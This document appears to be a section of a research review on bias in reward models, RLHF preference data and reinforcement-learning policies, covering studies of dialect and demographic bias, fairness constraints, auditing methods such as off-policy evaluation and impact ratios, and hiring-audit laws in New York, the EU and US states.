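Once ratings are combined, developers can't easily detect minority preferences. An 80% preference for answer A could mean that four raters in five always prefer it, or that every rater prefers it four times in five. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a result that developers cannot identify the different types of rater from comparisons of two answers and need rankings of three or more.

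### Whose opinions do reward models reward?

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models, mostly with data gathered in late 2024. Two of the data sets recorded people's opinions along with their backgrounds. OpinionQA has survey answers from 60 American demographic groups on 493 questions. PRISM has conversations in which people from many backgrounds gave feedback on language models' answers.

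Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how closely they matched the percentage of a group's members who chose each answer. On a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match), the reward models scored between 0.732 and 0.930 against all PRISM respondents together.

The order of the groups was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people earning under $30,000 better than they matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

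These results show that the models fit some groups better than others, but they may not show that the models favour those groups' opinions. A reward model that gives nearly equal scores to every answer would produce nearly equal percentages, so it would match whichever groups are most divided. Elle's measure can't distinguish this lack of preference from agreement with those groups.

The tests for stereotypes are easier to interpret. In an example from the BBQ data set, a Christian and a Muslim are seen fleeing a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. Without further evidence, the right answer is "unknown". Two of the seven reward models tended to score the stereotyped answer highest, while two others tended to favour "unknown". On the StereoSet data set, a different pair favoured stereotyped sentences. All seven did worse on BBQ questions about disabled people than on those about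 some other groups.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models by giving them a person's background or instructing them to answer as a member of a group. Steering barely changed how well their scores matched the group's opinions, and most models matched better without it. Steering made two models more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely.

More accurate reward models don't appear to be more biased. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences between demographic groups in the average scores that eight leading reward models gave, but the differences were smaller in the two models that ranked highest on a standard accuracy test.

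A reward model can also work less well for people who write in a particular dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a program to translate the prompts and answers in 1,843 comparisons into African American English, then tested 17 reward models on both versions. All 17 matched the original human choices less often on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average. When one prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, a reward model scored a refusal above an answer containing the PIN in mainstream English, but below it in African American English.

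All 17 reward models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. Awkward translation may partly explain this, because results were mixed on text that people had written themselves. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no significant difference. However, Mire and colleagues had to score this text without a prompt, which the models were not designed for. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a general tendency to score the dialect lower.

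### Training a separate reward model for each group

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how averaging preferences affects groups that disagree. They simulated three groups of 20 raters: one preferred concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts, following their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time.

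Gopinadh and colleagues trained one reward model on all the comparisons. They then used a program to sort the comparisons into three clusters, without giving it each rater's group, and trained a separate reward model on each cluster. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with raters they had not been trained on.

| Group of raters | One reward model | Three reward models |
|---|---|---|
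| First | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Third | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst group | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Separating the raters clearly helped, since accuracy rose for all three groups. The smaller gap between groups is weaker evidence of a benefit, because each group supplied only about 80 test comparisons, and chance alone could easily move a group's accuracy by five or six points. The second group also went from the highest accuracy to the lowest, so the remaining gap disadvantages a different group than the original one did.

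Gopinadh and colleagues describe the second group as a majority and the other two as minorities, but all three had 20 raters. The single reward model was also less accurate overall than chance. This looks more like a model that failed to combine three incompatible tastes than one that learned only the majority's. The experiment tested only style preferences, used a very simple reward model, and didn't train a policy. It supports keeping conflicting ratings separate, but doesn't show how much averaging harms real minorities.

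### Raters under strain

The same rater may also judge differently on different days. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend weeks reading distressing material may start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. Their framework describes how such a shift would reach the trained model and how an auditor could look for it.

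Suppose strain affects a share f of the ratings and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ in each of them. The overall preference becomes

p = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the preference without strain. In one of their examples, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, so an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The fitted reward gap is only about 0.12. But with β at 0.1, a policy that started out giving both answers equally often would now give the comforting one about 77% of the time.

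Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because the shift pushes their choices in the same direction. If raters also influence one another or share the same workload, they provide less information than the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within teams, would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

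They make five predictions:

- A rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material.
- The effect on a trained model is strongest for prompts about trauma or loneliness, and weak for neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models spend more of an answer validating the user, and less of it redirecting them towards help.
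- When a prompt falls between emotional support and a safety refusal, they lean towards support.

An outsider can test the last four on published models, but testing the first requires a company's records of who rated what and when. Even a model that fits the pattern would be ambiguous evidence, because its developer might have asked for warmer answers. There is evidence that content moderators, who do similar work, experience psychological strain, but none yet that such strain has changed preference ratings. If it has, users in distress would be most affected.

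### A fairness constraint on the reward model

Choi and colleagues place a fairness rule inside the training of the reward model, as others have done for models that make decisions. Each comparison belongs to a group, and qᵢ is the average probability that the reward model gives to the human choice in comparisons from group i. The training fits the ratings as well as it can while keeping

|qᵢ − qⱼ| ≤ γ

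for every pair of groups, where γ is the largest gap allowed. A penalty grows whenever the gap exceeds the limit.

The rule that Choi and colleagues call demographic parity equalises how well the reward model predicts human choices for each group, not how often each group receives a benefit. Suppose raters choose between advice to interview and advice to reject equally qualified applicants. They choose "interview" in 80 of 100 comparisons about men and "reject" in 80 of 100 comparisons about women. A reward model that gives the more common choice for each group an 80% probability predicts both sets of choices equally well. It therefore satisfies the rule, but it rewards a policy for rejecting women.

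A "group" can mean the people a prompt describes, as in this example, or the people doing the rating. Choi and colleagues trained on PRISM, which groups its comparisons by the rater's background. With groups defined this way, the rule helps protect a minority's preferences from being lost, because it keeps the reward model from predicting one group's choices much better than another's. It doesn't directly protect the people the answers are about.

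They nevertheless found less stereotyping when they tested the reward models on BBQ. For questions without enough evidence to answer, the bias score (where zero means no bias) fell from 14.73 to 6.81 for Google's Gemma-2-2B, from 11.91 to 9.15 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.44 to 9.11 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on these questions changed little for Gemma and Qwen but rose from 42% to 47% for Phi-3.

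A version based on equalised odds, which also accounts for whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly, reduced bias less in all three models. The version that Choi and colleagues call "counterfactual" compares groups only among people who share a permitted trait, such as age, and does not use a causal model.

The cause of the improvement is uncertain. The higher scores come from the original language models, and the lower ones come from reward models trained on PRISM with the constraint. Training on PRISM without the constraint might also have lowered the scores. In this test, the reward model also chose directly among the answers, so the scores don't measure a policy trained with that reward model.

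Choi and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a constrained reward will be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, within a margin that shrinks as the reward model trains longer and solves the constrained problem more precisely. But this guarantee depends on their definition of fairness. The reward model in the hiring example already meets that definition, so the guarantee doesn't help the rejected women.

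### Does preference training only hide bias?

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models described African Americans favourably when a prompt mentioned race, but unfavourably when only the dialect of a text suggested it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this gap between open and covert bias was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. Preference training may therefore teach a model to avoid open prejudice while leaving covert prejudice in place. Comparing released models could not settle this, because they differ in many ways besides preference training.

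In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) isolated the preference stage by training Meta's Llama 3 8B themselves with three methods. One was reinforcement learning with a reward model, and the other two learned directly from the comparisons. They then gave the model tweets in African American or standard English and measured which personality traits and jobs it associated with the writer.

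None of the methods changed the covert bias much, while associations with openly named races shifted more easily. Changing the preference data, training for longer or starting from a different model, Mistral, didn't remove the covert bias. Even translating the comparisons into African American English left the overall pattern in place. This is good evidence that the covert bias predates preference training, though both models were small and companies train their models much more extensively.

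*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that covert racial bias in Llama 3 70B was worse after all of the training that turns it into an assistant, which includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences. The model's agreement with openly racist associations fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when it had to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", it paired "black" with the negative word in 91.4% of answers, up from 64.1% before the training. An unbiased model would do so about 50% of the time.

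The trained model seems to have treated "black" and "white" as colours. It scored almost the same when the prompt made clear that they were colours, but only 38.5% when they were replaced with names such as DeShawn and Jake. Sun and colleagues think that the model's safeguards apply only when it detects that race is involved. That is plausible, but the model may also associate revolvers with "black" simply because many revolvers are black. The result is stronger evidence that the safeguards depend on obvious cues than that training made the model more prejudiced.

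Newer models show the same contrast in judgments about hiring. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All 19 were more likely to rate a person as hireable when the text used a Black name instead of a white one, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But every model was less likely to do so when a self-introduction with the same content was in African American English instead of standard English, by an average of 30.5 points.

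An employer who tested these models only by changing names would find no bias against Black applicants. The dialect test used just 15 pairs of introductions, and some of the penalty may be for informal writing in general. Either way, a test that changes only names would miss it. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. That fits the results, but the study didn't test the models before the training that would have corrected it.

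Mentioning race or dialect does not reliably trigger the safeguards. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that naming a text's dialect often increased the bias, contrary to the 2024 result. In a small test of 15 sentence pairs, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found that Claude Haiku assigned writers of African American English the job of janitor 14 times and software engineer once. For the same sentences in standard English, it chose janitor 8 times and software engineer 7 times.

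Training doesn't always reduce open bias. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models choose between pairs of job applicants in 177 occupations. The résumés stated each applicant's sex, race and disability status. Fully trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black applicants 8% more often than white ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than those without a disability.

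Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten of the models with their untrained versions. After training, the advantages for women and Black applicants had grown about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled applicants was about 2.5 times as large. But the untrained models had chosen almost at random, and training made them far more sensitive to everything on a résumé. The weight on qualifications grew more than the disability penalty did, to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its earlier level. Disabled applicants therefore lost more often after training, but they needed a smaller advantage in qualifications to make up for the penalty.

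The training data may explain why disability fared worst. In the safety examples used to train one of the models, Olmo 3, content supporting equal treatment was 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. However, these were example answers for the model to imitate, not preference ratings, and the comparison can't show which stage of training caused the change.

That could be tested, because the developers of Olmo 3 have published versions of the model from each stage of training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used them to trace a different bias, towards choosing harmless options. In one variant of the model, this bias hardly changed while the model learned to imitate example answers, then jumped when it learned from preferences about chat responses. The bias never appeared in another variant, whose preference data ranked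 the quality of reasoning. Running the résumé and dialect tests on the same intermediate versions would show whether the disability penalty comes from preference data, and whether training on that data changes the dialect penalty.

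## How can bias in the data or the policy be detected?

A single test can miss bias in a reinforcement learning agent, just as changing the names on résumés did not reveal the dialect penalty in language models. The bias can come from the records, the reward or the way people respond once the agent is in use, so an auditor needs to examine the data first, then the policy before launch, and the results afterward.

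### Checking the data

The first check compares the people in the records with the people the system will serve. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) did this for Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use a commercial search platform to shortlist candidates for employers. The platform's method is secret, and nothing suggests that it uses reinforcement learning. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in them, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Comparing selection rates within the data could not have revealed this absence. The agency also kept no record of candidates the platform left out of its search results, so nobody could check whether the search favoured some groups.

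Next, the auditor counts how often people in similar situations received each action, separately for each group, because a group with many records may still have few examples of a particular action. The auditor also has to find out what each entry means. Zhao points out that an "action" in a hospital's records may be an order that staff never carried out. A missing test result may show that a patient got less attention, and filling the gap with an average value hides that.

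Checking the reward requires a second measure of whatever the reward stands for. Obermeyer and colleagues used patients' illnesses as that measure when they compared Black and White patients with the same risk score. An auditor of a programme like PowerED could compare patients' reported risk with later overdoses or emergency visits. If group 2 has more emergencies than group 1 at the same reported risk, the reward probably understates group 2's risk.

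The last check on the data tests whether the state reveals the sensitive attribute. The auditor trains a separate model to guess each person's group from the state alone. In the earlier example, group 1 reported pain levels of 4, 6 and 8, while group 2 felt the same pain but reported 2, 4 and 6. Picking the more likely group from a single report would be correct for 140 of the 200 patients (70%), compared with 50% by chance. The auditor should also run the test on each patient's whole history, which may reveal more. Accurate guesses show that the information is available to the policy, but they don't show that the policy uses it.

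Liu and colleagues reviewed 467 studies of fairness in medical AI and found that researchers ran this last kind of test mostly on deep learning models. They also found that 200 of the studies looked for bias without trying to correct it, and that most of the others left its cause unclear. Not knowing the cause is a serious weakness, because a bad reward and a shortage of records need different corrections.

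### Estimating a new policy's results for each group

Before launch, the auditor can estimate how a policy would perform from data gathered under an old one, which is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method gives more weight to recorded decisions that the new policy would make more often:

w = π(a | s) / π_β(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, and π_β(a | s) is the behaviour policy's. For decisions made once per person, the estimated result for a group is the weighted average of its members' rewards, Σwr / Σw. The auditor calculates this for each group and compares the results.

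Suppose a group has five patients. One received a live call, which the old policy chose with a probability of 10% and the new one would choose with a probability of 80%, so that patient's weight is 8. The other four received recordings, which the old policy chose 80% of the time and the new one would choose 40% of the time, so each has a weight of 0.5. (These and the other worked figures below are invented.) The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients who would give about the same precision:

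n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 10² / (64 + 4 × 0.25) = 100/65 ≈ 1.5

The five patients therefore count as about one and a half. The estimated success rate would be 80% if only the patient who got the live call improved, and 20% if only the other four did.

With the same mix of weights, a group of 400 patients is only as informative as about 123 equally weighted patients, and a group of 25 as about 8. If half the patients improve, the margin of error is roughly 9 percentage points for the larger group and 35 for the smaller one. The auditor could easily find a large gap between groups where none exists, or miss a real one.

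Sequences of decisions are harder to evaluate, because a patient's weight is the product of the weights for each step. Suppose the old policy chose one of three calls at random each week, while the new policy always chooses one specific call. A patient whose recorded calls match the new policy's choices for all 12 weeks has a weight of 3¹², or 531,441, and everyone else has a weight of zero. With 207 patients, as in Wang and colleagues' data set, the chance that anyone matches is only about 1 in 2,600. Other methods need fewer exact matches but rely on further assumptions about how patients' conditions change.

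Weighting also fails if the behaviour policy never took an action that the new policy would take, because there are no results to weight. If doctors made the recorded decisions, the probability that they would choose each action is unknown, so the auditor has to estimate it, and will have the least data for a small group.

The main alternative is to train a model to predict the reward for each action. This gives steadier estimates, but they can be wrong for a whole group. A third method, called doubly robust estimation, combines the two. For each patient, it starts from the model's prediction and adds a weighted correction:

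q(s, π) + w × [r − q(s, a)]

Here q(s, a) is the predicted reward for the recorded action, and q(s, π) is the predicted reward averaged over the new policy's choices. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. But suppose a model trained mostly on group 1 predicts that a live call lowers risk by 4 points, when it lowers risk by only 2 points in group 2. The correction for group 2 then depends on that group's few patients and their uneven weights, which makes the estimate unreliable again.

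Zhao recommends reporting several estimates along with the effective sample size, and treating agreement between them only as a check, because they may share mistaken assumptions. They always share the assumption that the recorded reward is right. If the reward is money saved, an accurate estimate for each group shows only how much money the policy would save on that group.

### Swapping the sensitive attribute

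The simplest counterfactual test changes a protected attribute in the policy's input and checks whether the output changes, as Lighthouse Reports did with Rotterdam's model. It detects only direct use of the attribute, whereas the full test for counterfactual fairness also covers its indirect effects.

Wang and colleagues turn the full test into a score for a sequence of decisions:

U = max over z, z′ of (1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ 1[Aᵢₜ(z) ≠ Aᵢₜ(z′)]

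There are N patients and T weeks. Aᵢₜ(z) is the call that patient i would receive in week t as a member of group z, and the bracket counts 1 if changing the group changes the call. If 50 of 500 decisions change, U is 0.10. (The percentages given earlier for policies trained on PowerED's records are values of this score.)

A policy that picks calls at random, ignoring the patients, gets a perfect score of zero. The score also does not show who benefits, since 50 patients losing a live call count the same as 25 losing one and 25 gaining one. An auditor should therefore also report the direction of the changes and the policy's estimated value.

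The bigger weakness is that the test depends on a causal model. Suppose reports average 6 in group 1 and 4 in group 2, and the policy makes a live call at 5 or above and sends a recording below that. The averages fit a model in which belonging to group 2 lowers every report by 2 points, but also one in which it lowers every report by a third. Under the first model, a group 2 patient who reports a 3 would have reported a 5 in group 1 and received a live call, so the policy fails the test for this patient. Under the second, the patient would have reported 4.5 and still received a recording, so the policy passes.

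Wang and colleagues assume that a patient's individual circumstances add a fixed amount to whatever the model predicts from their group, past state and past call, which they acknowledge can be restrictive in practice. The model's estimate of a group's effect can also include the effect of another difference between the groups. For example, if the programme recruited most of group 2 from a hospital with milder cases, the auditor might wrongly conclude that belonging to group 2 lowers reported pain.

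The test also does not correct unfairness in past decisions. If a patient received only recordings for five weeks because of their group, the test for week six still takes those recordings as given. Wang and colleagues describe a stricter definition under which the decision could not depend on past calls either. It would correct more of the past unfairness but reduce the policy's value.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that flags individual decisions for a person to review when the estimated bias exceeds a threshold. A threshold tuned on one data set worked poorly on another, so each employer would need a labelled sample of its own decisions to set its threshold. If the threshold is too low, reviewers get more cases than they can handle, and if it is too high, they miss real harm.

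### Simulating many steps

A simulator can run the policy for months and show whether a gap between groups grows, which a test of single decisions may miss. But Zhao notes that simulations of health services may omit how the organisations themselves respond, and that people can tire of repeated messages.

The auditor can vary the doubtful assumptions and report when the policy stops being acceptable. In the earlier example of missed calls, group 1 completed 50 of its 60 live calls, which lowered its average risk score by 2.0 points. If the programme tolerates a gap of half a point between the groups, the policy is acceptable only if group 2 completes at least 38 of its 60 calls. Staff could check that within weeks of launch, which makes it more useful to them than a statement that the policy was fair in simulation.

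A silent trial, in which the policy makes recommendations for current patients but nobody acts on them, can resolve some of these doubts. The auditor can compare the recommendations across groups without putting anyone at risk, but cannot learn how the patients would have responded to the recommended treatments.

### Monitoring results by group

After launch, the auditor can directly measure what happens to each group. The records should include each action, its probability under the policy, the policy version and any staff override. The probabilities allow off-policy evaluation later. Overrides matter because they could make a fair policy unfair, for example if doctors cancel more of the live calls recommended for one group.

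Similar overall selection rates can hide large gaps within job categories. Suppose 28 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are shortlisted for low-paid jobs, while 20 of 100 women and 28 of 100 men are shortlisted for better-paid ones. The overall rate is 24% for both sexes, but for the better-paid jobs, women's rate is 71% of men's. This figure, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, is called the impact ratio. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

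Galdón-Clavell found a similar pattern in Barcelona. Men and women did about equally well overall, but women's impact ratio was 0.786 in shortlists for mid-salary jobs and 0.77 among people aged 46 to 55. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, though from only 285 records. The shortlisting gap between men and women also narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of a single year would have misrepresented the period.

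These results don't establish that the platform discriminated. The data did not include candidates' qualifications or experience, and nobody recorded the search terms the agency's staff used. The gaps could have come from the platform, the staff or differences among the applicants. Splitting the data many ways also creates false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one finds a gap that isn't there. The audit's finding of salary disparities in 15 of 20 sectors is harder to attribute to chance.

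### Paired tests by outsiders

Outsiders without access to a company's records can sometimes test for bias by sending the company two nearly identical cases and comparing the results. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested Meta, the owner of Facebook, by running pairs of adverts, one for a for-profit college and one for a public college, at the same time and with the same budget and target audience. Black students make up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The
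 researchers tested whether Meta's system would reproduce that difference in who saw the adverts.

Running the adverts together means that both are affected if more white users are online that day or if other advertisers pay more to reach them. A difference between the two adverts' audiences is therefore better evidence about Meta's system than the audience of a single advert.

Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so Imana and colleagues used North Carolina voter records, which do include it. Each audience had 15,000 Black voters from one set of areas and 15,000 white voters from another, so the researchers could infer viewers' race from the locations Meta reported. They repeated each test with the areas swapped, in case location itself made a difference.

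When the adverts used neutral pictures and text, the Black share of viewers was 2 to 7 percentage points higher for the for-profit college in all six tests, and the difference was statistically significant in five. When the adverts were based on the colleges' real ones, which showed students' faces, the gap was 9 to 13 points and was significant in every test.

This is strong evidence that the system showed the two adverts to different audiences, but it doesn't reveal why. The system may have learned from the colleges' past advertising, from what users clicked on or from how well they knew each college. Outsiders could not separate these explanations without Meta's data. (Education adverts also fell outside the system that Meta had built to reduce discrimination in adverts for housing, jobs and credit.)

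### When nobody recorded race

Often an auditor has the decisions but not the sensitive attribute. In Barcelona, 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender. For race, auditors in the United States often use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. A person with that surname lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures for each race gives a ratio of 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, so the estimated chance that this person is Black is 67%. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

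Errors in these estimates can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a bank approves 80 of 100 white applicants and 52 of 100 Black applicants, a gap of 28 points. Of the Black applicants, 60 live in mostly Black areas, where 24 are approved, and 40 live in mostly white areas, where 28 are approved. If the auditor counts the 40 Black applicants in mostly white areas as white, the approval rates become 40% for Black applicants and 77% for white applicants, and the gap appears to be 37 points. If the auditor instead counts 40 randomly chosen Black applicants as white, the gap appears to be about 20 points.

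Auditors can use the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to one group, so that the person above counts as two thirds Black and one third white. This keeps the uncertainty in the calculation, but the estimate can still be wrong if race affects decisions among people with the same surname and address, which is the effect an auditor is looking for. It is safer to check the method on a sample of people who have stated their race.

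### What New York's audits found

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some automated hiring tools since July 2023. An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios each year by sex, by race and by the two combined, and the employer must publish a summary. The law does not require tests for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require an employer to act if an audit finds a disparity.

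For tools that give each applicant a score, the auditor must compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers may use the scores very differently. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each group score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them come from group 1, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

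The rules also leave open whether an audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring process, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). In Barcelona, for instance, an audit of the platform alone would have missed the effect of the search terms that staff chose.

Few employers have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The missing audits do not prove that employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Each employer decides whether its tool does so, and two employers could reach different conclusions about the same software. An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it, since rejected applicants could use it in a lawsuit.

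*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all 116 audits that the team could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and none of these low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. In the smaller set that the students had found, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios, and each audit reports many ratios. But if employers with poor results tend not to publish, both figures make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

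Some of the audits contained little evidence about hiring. The law allows test data when real records are too few, and 16% of the reports used such data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results did not measure how the tool treats applicants. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

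A more common problem was missing information, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, a group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9, and 50 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 30% and the ratio 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70% of the published ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, and the figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as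 everyone else. Even so, a published ratio slightly above 0.8 is weak evidence that a tool treats groups equally.

### What other laws require

The EU's AI Act regulates the data more directly. Article 10 requires the training data of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must also examine the data for gaps and for biases likely to lead to discrimination. If a system keeps learning after launch, Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that its biased outputs influence its later inputs. The Act sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, and *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's duties as mostly self-regulatory. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such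 as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

American states have mostly avoided requiring a particular measurement of bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating and from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to notify applicants about such tools. It will not require bias audits, but courts may consider evidence of testing when someone alleges discrimination.

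LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado repealed its AI Act before it took effect and replaced it in May 2026. The new law is narrower and starts on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

Federal agencies have moved away from disparate impact cases since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority. The order removed much of the pressure on employers to measure their impact ratios. It did not repeal the employment statute that allows these claims, so applicants can still sue, as Derek Mobley did. But they have to obtain the data themselves, which has proved difficult for Mobley.

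## How can the data or the training be corrected?

A developer who finds bias can correct the records before training, or change the training so that the agent gives up some reward for a smaller gap between groups. The choice depends on the fault, since a method that corrects misreported pain won't fix a reward that measures money instead of health. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and old records, and the gains have usually been smaller on real records than in simulations.

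### New records, new weights and new labels

If a group has too few records, the obvious remedy is to collect more, but they must be records of the right action. In the earlier treatment example, the pessimistic agent needed 20 more treated patients from group B, and extra untreated patients made its decisions worse. Gajane and colleagues present learning by exploration, the approach used by the interview-screening bandit, as an alternative to correcting old data, because correction can be expensive and may make decisions less accurate.

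Reweighting changes how much each existing record counts. In an earlier example, group 2 made up 10% of the records but 40% of the population, and the agent chose a treatment that did more harm than good on average. Dividing each group's share of the population by its share of the records gives a weight of 0.67 (60/90) for each group 1 record and 4 (40/10) for each group 2 record. With these weights, the estimated average gain changes from 0.06 to the correct figure of −0.06, and the agent stops treating.

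But the weights add no information about group 2. With 1,000 records, 100 people now carry 40% of the weight, so the whole set is only as informative about the average as 500 equally weighted records. Weights that suit one set of people may also work poorly for another, as Amsterdam found in its welfare pilot.

If the reward is based on the wrong outcome, the developer has to base it on a different one. The agent that was rewarded for saving money sent a nurse to one patient but not to another who was equally ill. If it were rewarded for preventing complications instead, and visits prevented as many in both patients' groups, it would value the two visits equally. The developer needs a recorded outcome that is less biased than the old one, and even then a very pessimistic agent may hardly respond to the change.

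### Correcting the state week by week

None of this helps if the state itself is misleading, as when one group under-reports its pain. The preprocessing method of Wang and colleagues estimates what each patient would have reported as a member of every group, then trains the policy on those estimates. It has five steps:

1. Fit a model μ(s, a, z) that predicts a patient's next report and reward from the current report s, the call a and the group z.
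2. For the first week, subtract the average report in the patient's own group and add the average in the other group.
3. For each later week, work out how far the patient's report was from the model's prediction, and add that difference to the prediction for the other group.
4. Replace the state with the list of estimates for all groups, and the reward with the average of the estimated rewards, weighted by the size of each group.
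5. Train a policy on the new records with any offline method.

The third step, for a patient in group z and another group z′, is:

ŝₜ(z′) = sₜ − μ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, z) + μ(ŝₜ₋₁(z′), aₜ₋₁, z′)

Suppose first reports average 5.8 in group 1 and 3.8 in group 2. (The numbers in this and later examples are invented.) A group 2 patient who reports a 4 would have reported a 6 in group 1, so the new state is the pair (6, 4). A group 1 patient who reports a 6 gets the same pair, so the policy has to treat the two patients alike.

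The group 2 patient then has a live call. The model predicts that reports fall by one point after a live call in either group, which would give a 3 for this patient, but the patient reports a 2, one point lower than predicted. For group 1, the model predicts a 5, and subtracting the same one-point difference gives an estimate of 4. The second week's pair is therefore (4, 2). Each estimate depends on the previous one, so the programme has to calculate them from the first week onward and store them for as long as it uses the policy.

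The method carries the unexpected point across unchanged because it assumes that a patient's individual circumstances have the same effect in any group (the additive-noise assumption). It also assumes that there are no hidden confounders, which are unrecorded influences on both decisions and outcomes. PowERED's records meet this second assumption, but records of doctors' decisions may not.

The table shows how often a change of group altered the decision of policies trained on PowERED's records.

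| Sensitive attribute | Policy given the attribute | Attribute dropped | Records preprocessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 44% | 10% | 6% |
| Age | 59% | 10% | 8% |
| Sex | 61% | 8% | 7% |
| Ethnicity | 39% | 21% | 16% |

Preprocessing lowered the range to 6–16%, from 8–21% when the attribute was simply dropped. But these gains of one to five percentage points are about as large as the variation Wang and colleagues report across ten random splits of the data, and the one-point gain for sex could easily be chance. The policies' estimated value barely changed, but random choice did almost as well, so there was little value to lose.

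Preprocessing did better in the simulations, where it clearly outperformed dropping the attribute. Its remaining unfairness shrank as the number of simulated patients rose from 100 to 2,000, so PowERED's 207 patients may be too few to fit the model well. Preprocessing did reduce reward in the simulations, where the policy that used the attribute freely earned the most.

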